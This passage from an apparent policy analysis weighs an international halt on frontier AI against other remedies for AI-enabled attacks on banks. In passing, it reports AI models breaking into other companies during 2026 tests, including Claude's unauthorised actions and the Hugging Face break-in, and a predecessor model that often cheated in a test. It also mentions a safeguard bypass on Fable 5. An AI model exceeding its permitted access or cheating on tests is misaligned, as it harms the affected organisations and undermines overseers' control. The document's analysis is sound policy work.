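A halt would stop attackers from getting a stronger model every few months. Existing models might still improve somewhat, because people can write better software around them or pay for longer runs, and AISI thinks both would help Astra.

A treaty could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The Cairn attackers needed only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 to breach ten organisations, and they could go on using both. PauseAI's best reply is that halting early leaves room for imperfect enforcement. Today's free models fall well short of Astra, though Haigh expects one to match it during 2027. If governments stopped all developers before that happened, criminals would be stuck with much weaker tools. For banks, this is the strongest argument for a halt, but it loses most of its force once such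 a model is released.

A halt would not patch existing flaws either, but it could give defenders time to do so, because a fixed set of models will eventually run out of flaws it can find. Suppose a hypothetical bank fixes five flaws a week, today's models can find 520 flaws in its software, and without a halt a better model would reveal another 200 every six months. With a halt, the bank would fix all 520 in two years. Without one, its backlog would keep growing, because it can fix only 130 flaws in six months. This example ignores flaws in newly written code.

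| | Halt | No halt, same speed | No halt, faster fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| Flaws that new models reveal in a year | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Flaws fixed per week | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Flaws left after a year | 260 | 660 | 244 |

With a halt, the bank would finish after two years. Without one, it would fall further behind unless the new models also helped it fix flaws faster. The break-even point is a little under 13 fixes a week, more than two and a half times its present speed. So the case for a halt depends partly on whether AI will speed up patching as much as it has sped up discovery. The experience of 2026 suggests it has not yet done so. Crisanto and colleagues report that the company Cloudflare alone found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, some 400 of them high or critical in severity. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had patched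 hardly any of the bugs found with it.

A halt would also freeze the tools that detect and block attacks. PauseAI could answer that specialised tools would still improve and that defenders are far from exhausting what existing models can do. This seems right for the next year or two, but less convincing the longer a halt lasts, especially if some attackers ignore it.

The case for a halt is different for unintended autonomous action. A halt would not stop existing agents from acting this way, but it would keep agents from becoming more capable before anyone knows how to control them. One objection is that developers learn to control AI by building better models. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never cheated in the way its predecessor often did. Amodei, who opposes a halt, supplies a good answer to this objection in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls current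 models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, safety researchers could work for a long time without new models.

### How to check that nobody cheats

PauseAI's treaty proposal lists many ways to detect a forbidden training run. Inspectors could track AI chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and trace financial transactions, and governments could reward whistleblowers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the plan relies on this.

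Counting chips gets less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then fit under a limit of 10²⁵ in about two years, and an inspector who only counted operations would miss it. PauseAI anticipates this and suggests limiting the publication of new training methods and even the improvement of computer hardware, which would affect far more people than those at a handful of AI companies. The treaty would become stricter and more expensive to enforce every year.

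Inspection has drawbacks even when it works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the full text of a model agreement, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer losses. The paper still favours an agreement because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

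In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Their statement suggests that the means of enforcement aren't ready, which makes a treaty within Fournes's year much less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

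Opponents point to the record of nuclear treaties. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and that American protection of allies did more than the treaty to keep the number down. Four in over half a century is a better record than the article suggests, and three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. But an AI treaty would need an even better record to protect banks, because a single developer who broke the rules and published a model's parameters could make it available to criminals everywhere, while nuclear states do not usually give away their bombs.

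### Washington and Beijing

Fournes considers a US-China agreement more realistic than most people do and thinks the main obstacle is that political leaders do not fully grasp what the technology could do, according to *PauseAI Başkanı Fournes, bankaları aylar içinde yapay zeka saldırısına karşı uyardı*.

Simple game theory helps explain his point. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. PauseAI wants to change the incentives with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. But if leaders came to believe that winning the race would also harm the winner, each would prefer to stop as long as the other did. Assurance that the other would stop would then matter more than the threat of punishment. Cyberattacks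 on banks give both governments some reason to believe this, since criminals in either country could use a freely available model.

Neither government had accepted this view by the autumn. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was to call it a "Cold War playbook". Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American executives were coordinating to stop China from catching up.

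That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants both to work with China on safety and to restrict its supply of advanced chips. Chip controls may also make a later treaty harder to verify if they lead China to build a separate supply chain that outsiders can't inspect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an attack on banks that neither government ordered, but it would not limit which AI systems anyone may train. Fournes may be right that an agreement is more likely than most people think, but it could still be unlikely within a year.

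Supporters and opponents of a pause often talk past each other about who would take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks this in a dialogue where the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral American pause, even though the supporter repeatedly says that both countries would have to join. Anthropic has described a mutual pause. According to Fudan University's account of a report by the company, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification.

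In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes that the United States move first and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This is more plausible than an open-ended American halt because it allows development to resume, but it still depends on guessing correctly how much time the American lead allows.

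### Who wants to stop, and who does not

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

An American law would do little to prevent the kind of misuse seen so far. The attackers in the Cairn campaign used Chinese open-weight models, which the law would not cover, while US banks rely on American models for defence. The law would do more to prevent models from acting autonomously in unintended ways, because the models that broke into other companies during tests in 2026 came from American developers.

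David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on building more powerful AI. He also wants governments to restrict the expansion of computing capacity for advanced AI. He told Anadolu Ajansı that a moratorium was the only step that would really keep people safe, though he acknowledged the fear that countries would go on developing powerful AI in secret (*Yapay zeka uzmanından "yavaşlamanın" yetmeyeceği, ileri sistemlerin inşasının "durdurulması" gerektiği uyarısı*).

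Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called for a moratorium on training the most advanced models that would still let people use existing ones, Fakti.bg reports. He is an investor in Anthropic, so a moratorium could cost him money. Yoshua Bengio backed him and thought there might be only about six months left to stop or restrict the riskiest development. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, disagreed, saying people could keep control through appropriate rules.

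Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is an argument against a unilateral pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that in his September essay he briefly considered a worldwide pause but judged an agreement on one "unlikely". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to state plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone, and complains that he never explains why he thinks companies can build powerful AI safely.

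### Access for defenders first

Some remedies were already in place when Fournes spoke. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview so they could find and patch flaws before attackers had anything similar. JPMorgan Chase was among the first partners. In February, OpenAI introduced a more open approach called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which it releases a model to the public with safeguards and relaxes some of them for security workers who verify their identity. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant to help more readily with legitimate security work than the public GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

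The idea behind both programmes is sound as long as attackers have no comparable models. Defenders get a head start that lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up. But most banks and software makers are not among the chosen partners, and a head start helps only firms that can patch quickly. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, at the risk that an impostor passes the identity check or someone gets around the public model's safeguards.

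Such a weakness prompted the US export-control directive that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and offered selected defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. Crisanto and colleagues explain that officials were concerned about a bypass that could let people use Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. The US Commerce Secretary later allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the directive after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass.

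The episode shows that a government can restrict a closed model within days, far faster than anyone could negotiate a treaty. But the restriction applied by nationality, without distinguishing attackers from defenders. A bank in Frankfurt lost access along with any foreign criminal, while someone running an open-weight model was unaffected. *What Really Needs a Pause*, akmaier's reply to PauseAI's article about the directive, objects both to exclusion by nationality and to discussing powerful AI only as a danger. The first objection, at least, is fair, since foreign defenders lost tools too.

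### A slower pace with outside checks

Amodei proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment.

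His September plan had three parts:

- Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

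On 30 November he added an outline for US legislation. According to Common Dreams, it includes mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

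The waiting period restricts the use of a model to build the next one but does not by itself delay the model's sale to customers, which limits how much it would help banks. Observer suggests pacing releases instead, so that research continues but companies test each model thoroughly before wide release, much as drug makers test medicines. That could give banks time to patch their systems. Pacing releases would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because one of the models responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have acted on the warning signs that the company missed.

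Critics doubt that the checks would be strict enough. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the November plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approval could become a formality that lets companies continue dangerously. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the questions of who would choose the evaluators and whether competition law would let rival companies agree to restrict production. Thezvi reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

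The companies' record is mixed. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. Anthropic paused some work after Claude's break-ins, then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses show that companies can stop temporarily without a treaty. Fournes complained to Anadolu that the companies say they want to slow down but keep racing, and called for sanctions against them. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to lobby for his own proposals, which will be easier to judge once Congress has a bill to vote on.

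### Stronger defences and control without a pause

In an August letter, a hundred companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked for better defences against cyberattacks, Fakti.bg reports. Patching a flaw stops criminals, spies and stray agents from exploiting it whichever model they use, which no rule about models can do. But organisations still have to install the patches, and many have neglected such basic work for years.

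Patrice Caine, head of the French defence and cybersecurity company Thales, wants AI kept under human control through technical safeguards and government rules. He says Thales products used to block 2 million automated attacks a day and now block 25 million, and that the company needs AI to detect and stop attacks as fast as they come. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the number of blocked attacks is weak evidence of how dangerous they were, but his general point about speed is reasonable.

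Business Standard's headline, *AI pause is no solution, human control, safeguards key* (2026), overstates Caine's opposition to PauseAI. Caine said that people should not stop using AI, but PauseAI does not ask them to stop. He called a pause in development a difficult question, and he also wants an international framework comparable to the one for nuclear energy. The weak point in his position is the assumption that companies can keep AI under control, which several of them failed to do in tests during 2026.

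For banks, the most immediate control problem is the AI agents that customers let into their accounts. Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI AGENT Act with federal rules for agents that act on people's behalf, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*. He wants these agents to owe their users something like a financial adviser's duty of care. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, points out that an AI company could repay one victim but would go bankrupt if its agents emptied millions of accounts. Banks therefore also need a way to recognise agents and limit what they can transfer.

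The table compares the remedies by their likely effect on banks. The last column gives rough estimates.

| Remedy | Misuse | Unintended autonomous action | Unpatched flaws | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt with a fixed limit | Keeps attackers' models from improving much, but leaves released ones in use | Keeps agents from becoming more capable, but does not correct existing ones | Gives defenders time, but fixes nothing | Probably more than a year |
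| US-only halt | Little effect on foreign open-weight models | Limits future American models | Little effect, and may hold back defenders' tools | Months at the earliest, if Congress acts |
| Access for defenders first | Gives defenders a head start of some months | None | Finds flaws early, if software makers can patch them | Already in place |
| Slower pace with outside checks | Some, if governments can block unsafe models | Evaluators may catch dangerous behaviour during testing | Little direct effect | Voluntary steps now, laws later |
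| Slower release of new models | Delays access to new closed models | Little effect on accidents during testing | Gives defenders time to patch | Now, if companies agree |
| Stronger cyber defences | Works against any attacker's model | Also keeps out stray agents | Fixes them directly | Days for one patch, years for old systems |
| Human control without a pause | Safeguards help on closed models, but users can remove them from open-weight ones | Limits on access and human approval act directly | AI tools can speed up patching | Company safeguards now, international rules later |
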